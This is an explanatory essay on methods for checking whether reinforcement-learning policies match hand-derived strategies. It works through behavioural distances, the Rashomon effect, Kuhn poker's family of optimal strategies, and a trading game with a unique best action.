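# Testing whether a learned policy uses the same strategy as a hand-derived one

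## Equal scores, equal actions and equal mechanisms

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation a decision-maker can meet. People derive some policies from theory, working out on paper how to bet, steer or search. Other policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a neural network acts in an environment (usually a simulated one), receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. A fair number of problems now have both kinds of policy, and the two often score about equally well. Sometimes this is because the network has rediscovered the hand-derived strategy, but equal scores don't establish that, since policies that respond differently to the same situations can still get the same score.

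O'Connor, Ma and Genoni (2025), in *Bounding fidelity in quantum feedback control*, studied how to hold a group of atoms in a chosen quantum state despite noise from their surroundings. A detector monitors the atoms continuously, and a controller uses the readings to set the strength and phase of a driving field. The measure of success is fidelity, which is 1 when the atoms are exactly in the target state and 0 when their state has no overlap with it. They derived upper limits on the fidelity and a control rule that sets the field at each instant to bring the atoms closer to the target as fast as possible, then trained a small network on the same task. For a single atom with an adjustable field phase, where they already knew their rule was optimal, the network reached the same long-run fidelity. They took this as a sign that training can find the optimal strategy, "or at least a different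 strategy with the same performance".

The plots by O'Connor and colleagues compare fidelities, not the field settings that the rule and the network chose. The paper also contains some evidence that the settings differ. The network generally reached its steady state sooner than the rule did, particularly when the atoms started in an awkward state. O'Connor and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which counts fidelity over the whole run, whereas the comparison with the rule uses only the final fidelity. Two policies that take the same action in every state would, on average, settle equally fast. So in at least some of these cases the network was probably acting differently from the rule, even though the final fidelities agree.

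The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects in a run, and its expected value is the policy's score:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the quantum study the reward was $-\log_{10}(1-F)$, where $F$ is the fidelity, so it rose by 1 each time $1-F$ shrank tenfold. The *analytic baseline* is the hand-derived strategy that people compare with the learned policy. A *mechanism* consists of the intermediate quantities a system computes and the steps by which it turns them into an action. The physicists' rule has an explicit mechanism, a formula for calculating an angle from the quantum state. The network's mechanism is whatever its two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 units, compute, and the paper does not discuss it.

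One can claim that a network has the same score as the baseline, takes the same actions, or works by the same mechanism, and each claim is stronger than the one before. Two systems with the same mechanism take the same actions when they receive the same inputs, and two policies that take the same actions in every state they can reach have the same score. But policies with the same score can take different actions, and policies that take the same actions can work by different mechanisms.

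### A three by three grid

In a three-by-three grid, the start is the bottom left square and the goal is the top right. A policy can move one square in any of four directions, and each move subtracts one point from the score. The "right first" policy moves right until it meets the wall and then goes up, while "up first" goes up until it meets the wall and then moves right. Both reach the goal in four moves and score −4, which is the best possible score.

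Right first passes through four squares before the goal. In the starting square and the one beside it, moving either right or up would bring the goal closer, and right first moves right where up first would move up. In the bottom right corner and the square above it, both policies move up, but the wall leaves no other move that brings the goal closer. So they agree in two of the four states, and only where the move is forced.

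The score does carry some information here. Four directions in eight squares make $4^8 = 65{,}536$ deterministic policies, but only 16 of them take a shortest route from every square, because four squares have two good moves each and the other four have one. A perfect score from every starting square rules out all but those 16, but it doesn't show which of them the policy is. Some games similarly have a whole family of optimal strategies.

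Two machines can implement the right-first policy in different ways. One stores a lookup table with an action for each of the eight squares. The other follows a rule, moving right if there is no wall on its right and up if there is. On this grid, they make the same moves from every starting square. On a four-by-four grid, they first differ in the third square of the bottom row. The rule machine keeps moving right and reaches the new goal in six moves. The table's entry for that square is still "up", so the table machine climbs the third column to the old goal square, for which it has no entry.

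The larger grid is a *held-out condition*, a situation not used to train the network or to fit anything to it. Held-out conditions are good for ruling out particular rivals, in this case an eight-entry table. They don't rule out tables in general, because a fifteen-entry table would pass on the four by four grid. Showing that a mechanism is *identifiable* is much harder, because the available evidence must single it out from all its rivals.

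Sometimes testing two policies in a different environment would not tell them apart, because policies with identical actions can differ internally. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) reports such policies. Suppose two networks compute a value for each move and take the move with the highest value. In the starting square, the first network gives right 5.01 and up 5.00, while the second gives right 9 and up 1, so both move right. An *intervention*, meaning a deliberate change to a network's input or internal activity, would separate them. For example, adding a little noise to the values could change the first network's move but not the second's.

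### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians have long known a general version of this problem. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which Breiman (2001) called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is choosing the best five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of them usually have an error within 1% of the smallest. He wrote out three equations as an illustration, and only one variable occurs more than once in them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that people who model data in this way could not determine which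 model generated the data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) gives a definition that also applies to policies. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every chosen measure of performance, and they show multiplicity if they also differ by more than a chosen tolerance on some other measure. Right first and up first are a clear example if score is the performance measure and actions are the other measure. Because the tolerances are chosen, "the network matches the baseline" means little without a statement of how closely.

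The effect can also show up within a single training run. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, tracked how often a network's preferred action changes while it learns to play Atari video games. Late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped changing and was arguably as good as it could get, each update of the weights still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. They found that most of these changes were not swaps between buttons with the same effect. Little can therefore be concluded from a 5% disagreement between such a network and a baseline.

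### Measuring how far apart two policies are

A *behavioural distance* measures how much two policies' actions differ, averaged over a stated set of situations. Here $\pi$ is the learned policy, $b$ is the baseline, and $d(s)$ is the weight of situation $s$ in the average. The weights add up to 1. The *comparison states* are the situations together with their weights.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate,

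$$A=\sum_s d(s)\,\mathbf{1}\big[a_\pi(s)=a_b(s)\big],$$

where $a_\pi(s)$ and $a_b(s)$ are the actions that the two policies take (or take most often) and the bracket counts 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. It is easy to understand and crude. If one policy goes right 51% of the time and another 99% of the time, the agreement rate treats them as identical.

Total variation, which Schaul and colleagues use, keeps the probabilities:

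$$\mathrm{TV}=\sum_s d(s)\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\big|\pi(a|s)-b(a|s)\big|.$$

This is the amount of probability that must be shifted to turn one policy into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.48 for the pair just mentioned, with two possible moves. When both policies are deterministic, it equals $1-A$.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is the usual choice when people think of one policy as a prediction of the other:

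$$\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a b(a|s)\log\frac{b(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The divergence's value depends on which policy comes first. When the baseline is deterministic, as many analytic baselines are, the order written here reduces the divergence to the average of $-\log\pi(a_b(s)|s)$, which penalizes the network for not putting all its probability on the baseline's action. In the opposite order, the divergence is infinite if the network gives any probability to an action that the baseline never takes. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024) raise another drawback in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which is that divergences of this kind do not obey the triangle inequality. Two networks can each be close to the baseline and still be further from each other than the sum of those two distances, which complicates comparing several networks with one baseline.

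For continuous actions $u$, such as the strength of a field, the natural measure is the root-mean-square difference:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_s d(s)\,\big(u_\pi(s)-u_b(s)\big)^2}.$$

The difference between two policies' actions is in the units of the action, so it needs to be compared with a reference, such as the typical size of the baseline's own action. For angles, the difference also has to account for wraparound, since field phases of 359° and 1° are two degrees apart but simple subtraction gives 358. Subtraction is also misleading when action numbers are only labels. Hu and colleagues give the example of three policies that always take action 1, action 4 and action 5 respectively. A distance computed on the action numbers puts the second policy three times as far from the first as from the third, although the numbering may be arbitrary.

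All these measures compare responses to the same situation. They leave out where each policy ends up. The *occupancy measure* includes that. In the form that Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024) use in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, it is

$$v_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. For runs of fixed length a plain average over the steps does the same job. On the three by three grid, the routes of right first and up first have no combination of square and action in common. The total variation between their occupancy measures is therefore 1, the largest possible value, although the agreement rate along either route is one half.

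Nkhumise and colleagues measure the gap between two occupancy measures with the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the least amount of work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is probability times the distance it has to travel. (If moving by one square costs 1 and changing the action costs 1, the two grid routes are at distance 2.) The attraction of this measure is a bound that ties it to the score:

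$$|J(\pi)-J(b)|\le\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,W_1(v_\pi,v_b),$$

where $L$ is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. Policies that spend their time in nearly the same way must have nearly the same score. With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front is $100L$, so in practice the guarantee can be loose. And there is no bound in the other direction. On the grid the left-hand side is zero and the distance on the right is large.

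Occupancy measures don't capture what a policy would do in states it never reaches. For example, right first never reaches the top left corner from the usual start, so changing what it does there leaves its occupancy measure from that start unchanged.

### The choice of comparison states

The weights $d(s)$ look like a technicality, but they can settle the result. Here is the agreement rate between right first and up first, on the small grid and on one of nine by nine squares:

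| Comparison states | 3 by 3 grid | 9 by 9 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Squares on right first's route | 50% | 50% |
| Every square except the goal, equally weighted | 50% | 20% |
| Only squares with two good moves | 0% | 0% |
| Only squares with one good move | 100% | 100% |

The policies are the same throughout. An author who wanted to report high or low agreement could get either without a single false statement.

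Published measures differ in how they weight states. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write each policy as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each action, and measure the distance between the two matrices. This counts every state equally, including states that no run reaches. Hu and colleagues start from a sum over all possible observations and then restrict it to those that occur in the actual task, which may be a small fraction of them. Schaul and colleagues accept several weightings as reasonable, including the states met in training, the long-run states of some fixed policy, and (for toy problems) all states equally. Comparing a network with a baseline seems to require at least two numbers, one on the states the network visits and one on the states the baseline visits. If the network spends its time in a region the baseline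 never visits, a measurement on the baseline's states alone will miss this.

In games with known rules, it is easy to leave out forced moves or report them separately. Unimportant moves are harder to handle because nobody has a list of them. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, estimated which moves are unimportant by replacing a trained policy's action with a default, such as "repeat the previous action", in a random selection of states. After many such runs, they ranked the states by how strongly replacing the action there was associated with failure. They then built pruned policies that kept the original actions only in the top-ranked states and took the default elsewhere. In small grid worlds, a pole-balancing task and several Atari games, the pruned policies did about as well as the originals, or slightly worse, while taking the default action in most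 states, often 90% of them.

This makes raw agreement rates less informative. Two policies that mostly repeat their previous action may agree in nine states out of ten but act quite differently in the states that decide the run. Weighting states by how often they come up does not fix this, because Pouget and colleagues found visit frequency to be a poor guide to importance. In the pole-balancing task, the pole is near the centre most of the time, but the decisions that matter come when it is about to fall. One could instead weight each state by how much the score would drop if a policy took the other's action there. That removes unimportant moves, but it also removes exact ties, which are the only places on the grid where the right-first and up-first policies differ. I would not expect any single weighting to both ignore unimportant moves and detect differences at ties.

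Good policies also agree simply because they are good. Research that compares human vision with image-recognition networks has a correction for this. If two observers are right with probabilities $m$ and $p$ and their errors are unrelated, they will be right together or wrong together at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}}=mp+(1-m)(1-p).$$

If both sides are 95% accurate, the overlap expected by chance is 90.5%, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, so overlap mostly reflects accuracy. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$, where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed overlap and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the overlap expected by chance. An observed overlap of 95% then gives a kappa of about 0.47. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) concludes that, when accuracy is near the ceiling, the few errors are the most informative trials. But kappa is undefined if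 neither side makes errors, and it is 0 if exactly one side is perfect, whatever the other does, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows. An optimal baseline makes no errors, so the states to look at are those where several moves are equally good.

### Fitting a family of strategies

A learned policy rarely copies a baseline exactly. It may follow the same idea with a different constant, and the distances above would then show a mismatch but not its kind. The solution is to use a *parameterised generalisation*, which is a family of strategies with free parameters that includes the analytic baseline.

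The quantum rule lends itself to an illustration (O'Connor and colleagues did not run this fit). Their $N$ atoms together have $N+1$ levels, and the rule sets the field so as to reduce, as fast as possible, the average distance from the target level $m_T$. Put an exponent on that distance:

$$C_q=\sum_m a_m\,|m-m_T|^{q},$$

where $a_m$ is the probability of finding the atoms at level $m$. The published rule has $q=1$. As $q$ approaches 0, $C_q$ turns into one minus the fidelity, a cost that the physicists also tried. The procedure then goes as follows.

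1. Write down the family and check that some setting of the parameters gives back the baseline, here $q=1$.
2. Record the network's actions in a set of states, and find the parameter values that minimise a behavioural distance between the network and the family. Here that means the $q$ whose field phases lie closest to the network's.
3. Freeze the parameters and measure the distance again in held-out conditions, such as a damping rate that played no part in training or fitting.
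4. Compare the remaining error with that of the original baseline, with that of rival families fitted in the same way, and with the *between-seed difference*, which is how much networks trained identically from different random starts differ from one another.
5. Simulate play from members of the family with known parameters, run the same fit on it, and check that the known values come back.

The last step is easy to skip, but it would catch a serious problem in this example. A single atom has two levels, so the distance from the target is either 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power $q$ leaves it unchanged. Every positive $q$ therefore gives the same rule, and a fit to the single-atom network would return an arbitrary value. With four atoms, $q$ affects the action only in some states. The controller sets one field phase, but there are four phase differences between neighbouring levels.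 If the target is the top level and those four differences are equal, one setting suits them all and every $q$ leads to the same action. According to O'Connor and colleagues, collective damping (the atoms' joint loss of energy to their surroundings) helps to keep the phases aligned in this way, and lets many cost functions approach the best fidelity. The long-run states in which they compared fidelities are therefore poorly suited to estimating $q$.

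Switching the damping off gives a better test. Without damping, the published rule failed to bring four atoms to full fidelity because the phases drifted out of alignment, while a network succeeded by giving up some fidelity early on to keep them aligned. Perhaps no value of $q$ describes this strategy, since every rule in the family takes only the next instant into account, and in that case a large remaining error would itself be a finding.

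The difference between networks trained from different seeds indicates how small an error is worth trying to reduce. Suppose the original baseline misses the network's phase by 20 degrees, the fitted family misses it by 6, and networks from different seeds typically differ by 5. The family then accounts for most of what the networks have in common. If the networks differed by only 1 degree, the remaining 6-degree error would probably include something systematic that all the networks do and the family lacks. If they differed by 15, the fitted $q$ might describe one particular network but be a poor guide to what training tends to produce.

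Even a close fit proves little if the family is very flexible. Breiman, citing an older textbook, notes that the number of parameters biases the closeness of a fit, and recommends cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest) or a separate test set. On the grid, suppose a family has a separate set of move probabilities for each of the eight squares. It includes right first, up first and every other policy that looks only at the current square, so a perfect fit is no evidence for right first. Testing on the four by four grid reveals the problem, because the family has no parameters for the new squares and can't predict moves there.

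Even in held-out conditions, a second neural network trained to imitate the one under study might predict its actions very well without using the hand-derived strategy. The test therefore needs rival families. The baseline's structure can be credited if a family built on it predicts better than an equally flexible family without it, or does as well with far fewer parameters. The fitted value of $q$ also matters. If it is 1.02 with a small remaining error, the network acts much as the published rule does, whereas a value of 0.2 with the same error means that the family describes the network well but the published rule does not.

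## Two solved games: many optimal strategies, and only one

We can infer more about a network's actions from a good score in some games than in others. In Kuhn poker, a card game small enough to solve by hand, the first player has infinitely many optimal strategies with equal scores. In a trading game between a broker and a client, every state has one best action, and any other action lowers the score by a calculable amount.

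### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, published in 1950, describes a game with three cards, nowadays usually a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and draw a card. The first player either checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. If both players check, the higher card wins the antes. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. The winner of a hand gains one or two chips.

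A player should never call with the jack, which can't win a showdown, or fold the king, which can't lose one. A player with the queen has no reason to bet, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. Kuhn showed that leaving out such moves discards no optimal strategy. That leaves five probabilities. The first player bets the jack with probability $a$, calls with the queen with probability $b$ after checking and facing a bet, and bets the king with probability $c$. After a check, the second player bluffs with the jack with probability $h$. Facing a bet, the second player calls with the queen with probability $x$.

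There are six equally likely deals. Suppose that the first player has the jack and the second the queen. If the first player bets, the queen folds with probability $1-x$, which wins one chip, or calls with probability $x$, which loses two, so the bet is worth $1-3x$ on average. If the first player checks, the queen checks as well and the jack loses one chip. The average is $a(1-3x)-(1-a)$, or $a(2-3x)-1$. The other deals work the same way:

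| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | $a(2-3x)-1$ |
| Jack | King | $-1-a$ |
| Queen | Jack | $1+h(3b-2)$ |
| Queen | King | $-1-b$ |
| King | Jack | $1+h(1-c)$ |
| King | Queen | $1+cx$ |

Adding the rows and dividing by six gives the first player's expected score per hand:

$$V=\frac{a(1-3x)-b+cx+h(3b-1-c)}{6}.$$

The same expression is easier to read after some rearrangement:

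$$V=-\frac{1}{18}+\frac{(x-\tfrac13)(c-3a)+(h-\tfrac13)(3b-1-c)}{6}.$$

If the second player chooses $h=x=\tfrac13$, both products are zero and the first player scores $-1/18$ whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. This is the second player's only optimal strategy. It is useless for finding out how a trained network plays, although people would naturally choose it as the test opponent. A network that always bluffs with the jack and never bets the king gets the same score as an optimal one. A score of $-1/18$ shows only that the network avoids plainly bad moves, such as betting the queen, which lose chips against this opponent.

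The products also vanish, for every $h$ and $x$, if the first player chooses $c=3a$ and $b=a+\tfrac13$. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, $a$ runs from 0 to $\tfrac13$. These strategies form a line in the space of the three probabilities, and they are the first player's optimal strategies, which guarantee the best possible average result against any opponent. No other strategy is optimal, because the second player can take advantage of it. If $c>3a$, the second player gains by never calling with the queen, and if $c<3a$, by always calling. When $3b-1-c$ isn't zero, the second player can gain in the same way by adjusting $h$.

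A strategy's *exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent gains over the game's value. For example, the passive strategy $a=b=c=0$ scores $-h/6$, which is $-1/18$ against the optimal opponent but $-1/6$ against one who always bluffs, so its exploitability is $1/9$.

Strategies on the line all score the same against an opponent whose only mistakes are wrong values of $h$ and $x$. Their scores differ only if the opponent makes one of the plainly bad moves. If the opponent also calls every bet with the jack, a player who bets the king wins two chips from the jack instead of one. This adds $c/6$ to the score. On the line $c/6=a/2$, so the total is $-1/18+a/2$. An opponent who bets the queen after a check has the opposite effect, because a player who checked the king will call and win an extra chip. The score is then $1/9-a/2$.

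The table compares both ends of the line with the passive strategy. Apart from the stated habit, each opponent plays optimally.

| Opponent | Line, $a=0$ | Line, $a=1/3$ | Passive, $a=b=c=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Never bluffs with the jack | −1/18 | −1/18 | 0 |
| Always bluffs with the jack | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/6 |
| Calls every bet with the jack | −1/18 | 1/9 | −1/18 |
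| Bets the queen after a check | 1/9 | −1/18 | 1/9 |

Every strategy on the line earns $1/9$ against an opponent with both of the last two habits, so results against even a very weak opponent may not reveal $a$.

### Placing a network on the line

Zero exploitability shows that a network's strategy is on the line of optimal strategies, but not where on it. Finding $a$ from scores alone requires a suitable weak opponent and many hands. The standard deviation of the winnings from one hand is between one and two chips, so estimating $a$ to within about 0.02 against the jack-calling opponent takes about 10,000 to 40,000 hands. Counting how often the network bets its jacks gives the same precision in about 1,200 hands if $a$ is near 0.2. Anyone with access to the network's output probabilities can read $a$ from them without playing any hands.

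The line is a parameterised generalisation, with $a$ as the free parameter. Suppose a network bets the jack 25% of the time, calls with the queen 55% of the time and bets the king 70% of the time. The closest point on the line has $a=0.233$, which predicts 23%, 57% and 70%, and the network's exploitability is only about 0.011 chips per hand. But if the analytic baseline were the member with $a=0$, which never bets the jack or the king, the same network would differ from it by 25, 22 and 70 percentage points. A comparison with one optimal strategy can therefore reject a network that plays almost optimally.

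The clearest published result on which optimal strategy self-play converges to comes from a table of probabilities, not a neural network. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) plays a game against itself and records how much more each alternative would have earned at each decision. It then shifts probability towards the alternatives that would have earned more, and the average of its strategies approaches an optimal one. In *Preference-CFR*, Ju, Tellier and colleagues (2024) ran CFR on Kuhn poker from random starting strategies, thirty times for each setting. It converged to $a=0.2$ whatever the starting strategy. When they changed the update rule to give extra weight to preferred actions, it converged about as fast to other points on the line of optimal strategies.

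The bluffing rate of 20% is therefore a product of the algorithm, because every rate from 0 to a third is equally good. Even thirty training runs that agree on 20% are not evidence that it is the right rate. The position along the line can also change during training, as it did for the average strategies of CFR and a faster variant in a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

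In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) did something close to the fit described above. They measured the squared error between learned Kuhn probabilities and the optimal family, and how often the learner chose plainly bad moves. A version of CFR that samples hands got close to zero on both measures, while Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves from random playouts, settled slightly outside the optimal family.

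There is less evidence for neural networks. In *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on Kuhn poker by self-play until its exploitability was close to zero, then read off its decision probabilities. With exploitability that low, its strategy must have been near the line of optimal strategies. Their aim was to map the game's trade-offs by generating random strategies around the trained one, rather than to measure its value of $a$. Published values of $a$ for self-play networks are hard to find, although calculating one takes only three output probabilities.

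Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, compared networks by their winnings. Their agent takes in a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, and its training includes deliberately flawed opponents. Against such opponents in Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 betting units per hand, compared with about 0.03 for a network trained only against earlier versions of itself, and they report no loss of performance against optimal opponents. The table above would lead one to expect this pattern, because agents that win equally against an optimal opponent can win different amounts against weak ones. But winnings don't show where on the line either agent was, and an agent that adapts to its opponent has no single value of $a$. One would have to fix or hide the record of earlier hands before measuring the three probabilities.

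Which optimal strategy a learner finds can matter in other games too. In von Neumann's poker model, one player also has infinitely many optimal strategies. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) reports that CFR found one that is not admissible, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Evolutionary optimisation came close to the admissible one. The optimal strategies along the line in Kuhn poker can't be ranked this way, because opposite ends of the line do best against the two weak opponents in the table.

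Two players can play differently and get similar results without both being optimal. In Leduc hold'em, a somewhat larger poker game, *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) found that a reinforcement-learning agent bluffed more conservatively than CFR but more successfully, and performed comparably overall. Ju and colleagues suspect that Leduc has only one optimal strategy, because giving preferred actions extra weight made no lasting difference there unless they also allowed some loss. If they are right, at least one of the two bluffing styles is a mistake, and the comparable results mean only that the mistake made little difference in those matches.

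Kuhn poker has a line of optimal strategies for the first player only because the bet equals the ante. Kuhn also solved the game for other stakes. With a bet smaller than the ante, the first player has a single optimal strategy, which always bets the king. With a bet between one and two antes, the first player should never bluff with the jack and should always check the king first. Cutting the bet to 0.9 chips therefore leaves one optimal strategy, with $a$ at about 0.31, but the corresponding strategy that never bluffs loses only about 0.01 chips more per hand. That difference might well be too small for a training algorithm to detect, so a unique optimum doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

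### A game with one best action in each state

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) studies a trading game in which this problem can be measured exactly. A broker fills orders from clients, one of whom is an informed trader with a private signal about where the price is heading. Filling the orders leaves the broker with an inventory, which the broker adjusts by trading in the open market. The cost of trading rises with the square of the speed, but trading slowly exposes the broker to price movements and to a penalty on any inventory left at the end. The action $v$ is the broker's trading speed. The state $x$ (unrelated to the poker probability) consists of the two inventories, the accumulated effect of trading on the price, the informed trader's signal, and the flow of orders from uninformed clients.

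Other researchers had already solved the game in continuous time. Wong and Campajola divided it into 5,000 steps and solved that version. This version is a linear-quadratic problem, which means that the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of the present state and action. Such problems can be solved exactly by working backwards from the last step.

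1. Let $V^*_k(x)$ be the expected reward from step $k$ onwards under the best possible play. After the last step it is zero.
2. Suppose that $V^*_{k+1}$ is quadratic in the state. The reward at step $k$ plus the expected value of $V^*_{k+1}$ is then a quadratic function of the action. The coefficient $\chi_k$ of $v^2$ is negative, so the function is a parabola with one peak.
3. The peak lies at $v=K_kx$, where the recursion gives the row of numbers $K_k$. This is the best action, and there are no ties.
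4. Substituting the best action gives $V^*_k$, which is again quadratic, and the calculation moves back one step.

A parabola falls away from its peak by its leading coefficient times the squared distance. An action $v_k$ in state $x_k$ therefore costs $-\chi_k(v_k-K_kx_k)^2$ compared with the best one, assuming the best play afterwards. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_k+V^*_{k+1}(x_{k+1})-V^*_k(x_k)\,\big|\,x_k,v_k\big]=\chi_k\,(v_k-K_kx_k)^2.$$

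Now add this up over a whole run of the learned policy $\pi$. Each $V^*$ term except the first cancels with its neighbour, and the first is the best achievable score $J^*$. This leaves

$$J^*-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k(-\chi_k)\,(v_k-K_kx_k)^2\right].$$

The shortfall in payoff is a weighted sum of squared action differences, so it is itself a behavioural distance. The comparison states must be those that the learned policy visits, and the game determines the weights. On the three by three grid, and along the line in Kuhn poker, policies could take different actions and still have zero shortfall. Here, a learned policy with zero shortfall must take the best action in every state it visits, although the network could still compute that action by a different method.

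Each step's squared action difference has a tiny weight in the loss. Wong and Campajola compared the continuous-time rule with the 5,000-step one and found a root-mean-square action difference of 0.003389 and a loss of $1.383\times10^{-8}$. These figures imply a weight of about $2.4\times10^{-7}$ per step, which is the execution-cost coefficient (0.0012) times the step length (0.0002). Over a full run, the loss is therefore roughly 0.0012 times the mean squared action difference.

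### What the trained networks did

Wong and Campajola trained their networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used two types of network: a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step. They trained each from five random seeds for four million transitions, equivalent to 800 complete runs of the game. They chose the best saved version of each network on 50 validation paths and tested it on 250 others. Trading speeds could range from −100 to 100, and the reference action was the exact solution, clipped to that range.

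Without uninformed orders, the feedforward networks had an average loss of 0.045 (95% interval ±0.031 across seeds) and a root-mean-square action error of 5.494 (±2.163). The LSTMs did worse, with a loss of 0.688 and an error of 16.304. Wong and Campajola conclude that the feedforward network approaches the reference strategy.

That seems fair as long as "approaches" doesn't mean "matches". An error of 5.5 is larger than it looks on a scale from −100 to 100, because the reference rarely uses most of that scale. They calculated that it has at most about a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding 100 in either direction at any point in a run, which implies a standard deviation of no more than about 23 at any step. The network's typical error is therefore at least about a quarter of the reference action's typical size, and the difference could be seen in a plot of the two trading speeds. The error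 adds little to the cost because the weights are so small and squaring further shrinks the effect of small errors. An error of 2 would add only about 0.005.

The conversion also works backwards. A loss of 0.045 means that the root-mean-square action difference can't be much more than $\sqrt{0.045/0.0012}\approx6$, and guaranteeing a ten times smaller difference takes a hundred times smaller loss. This game differs most from Kuhn poker in that the score alone limits how differently the network acts, whereas in Kuhn poker a perfect score against the optimal opponent puts no limit on $a$, $b$ or $c$.

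Wong and Campajola tested whether the networks could express the reference strategy by training networks of the same design with supervised learning, using the reference action as the correct answer in each state. The feedforward networks had an average error of 2.31 on test states generated by the reference policy, and 2.06 when they controlled the simulator themselves. A network of this size can thus represent the reference action more closely than PPO learned it, and most of the 5.494 error must come from the difficulty of learning from rewards.

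The supervised LSTMs show that the result of a comparison can depend on which states are used. On the reference policy's states, their error was 2.62, nearly as low as the feedforward networks'. When the LSTMs chose the actions themselves, their error ranged from 11.85 to 339.70 depending on the seed. The highest figure is larger than the permitted range allows, so it must involve unclipped actions. Small errors presumably took these networks to states unlike those in their training data, where they made larger errors.

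PPO did much worse when uninformed clients placed random orders. Wong and Campajola also tested controllers that could not see the informed trader's inventory or signal. One of these, the certainty-equivalent controller, estimates the hidden quantities from past trades and puts them into the exact formula. The last column below shows the shortfall predicted by the rule of thumb, 0.0012 times the squared error.

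| Controller | Information | Payoff | Shortfall | Action error | Predicted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped reference | Full | 0.1303 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty-equivalent | Partial | 0.1297 | 0.00061 | 0.732 | 0.00064 |
| PPO, feedforward | Full | −7.060 | 7.191 | 20.449 | 0.50 |
| PPO, LSTM | Full | −39.194 | 39.324 | 31.284 | 1.2 |
| PPO, feedforward | Partial | −21.680 | 21.810 | 24.819 | 0.74 |
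| PPO, LSTM | Partial | −24.108 | 24.238 | 26.585 | 0.85 |

The prediction is almost exact for the certainty-equivalent controller but too low by a factor of 14 or more for the PPO networks. This is likely due to clipping, because the identity holds for the unclipped best action, while the action errors in the table are relative to the clipped one. If a network builds up a large inventory, the unclipped best action may be to trade at a speed of several hundred, which the rules don't allow. The clipped reference then trades at 100, and if the network does too, the action error at that step is zero, even though the inventory still costs money. The action error therefore understates how badly these networks play, and it would be wrong to read 20.449 as about four times as bad as 5.494.

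The two settings also differed in how much random exploration the networks started with. The feedforward networks that did well without uninformed orders began training with a standard deviation of about 20 in the trading speed, compared with 1 in the setting with uninformed orders. Some of the deterioration could come from this change instead of the randomness that uninformed orders add. Wong and Campajola also ran the supervised check only without uninformed orders. The exact rule for the harder setting adds only one linear term, so the same networks can probably represent it too, but the experiment didn't test this.

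They did find a plausible cause for the poor learning. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses its predictions to judge which actions were better than expected. At 120 test states, they checked whether the critic ranked two actions 20 units apart in the same order as simulated returns did. The rankings matched 51.7% of the time, about as often as chance. The small weights are probably a large part of the reason. Choosing an action 20 units from the best one lowers the payoff by about 0.0001 at that step, assuming the best play afterwards, while the payoffs of these policies fall short by several whole units. The reward for finding the unique best action is therefore very hard to detect.

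Adding the change in $V^*$ to the reward at every step should help, because the expected reward then equals the negative squared difference between the chosen action and the best one. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95% interval runs from −5.00 to 8.14, so the benefit is uncertain.

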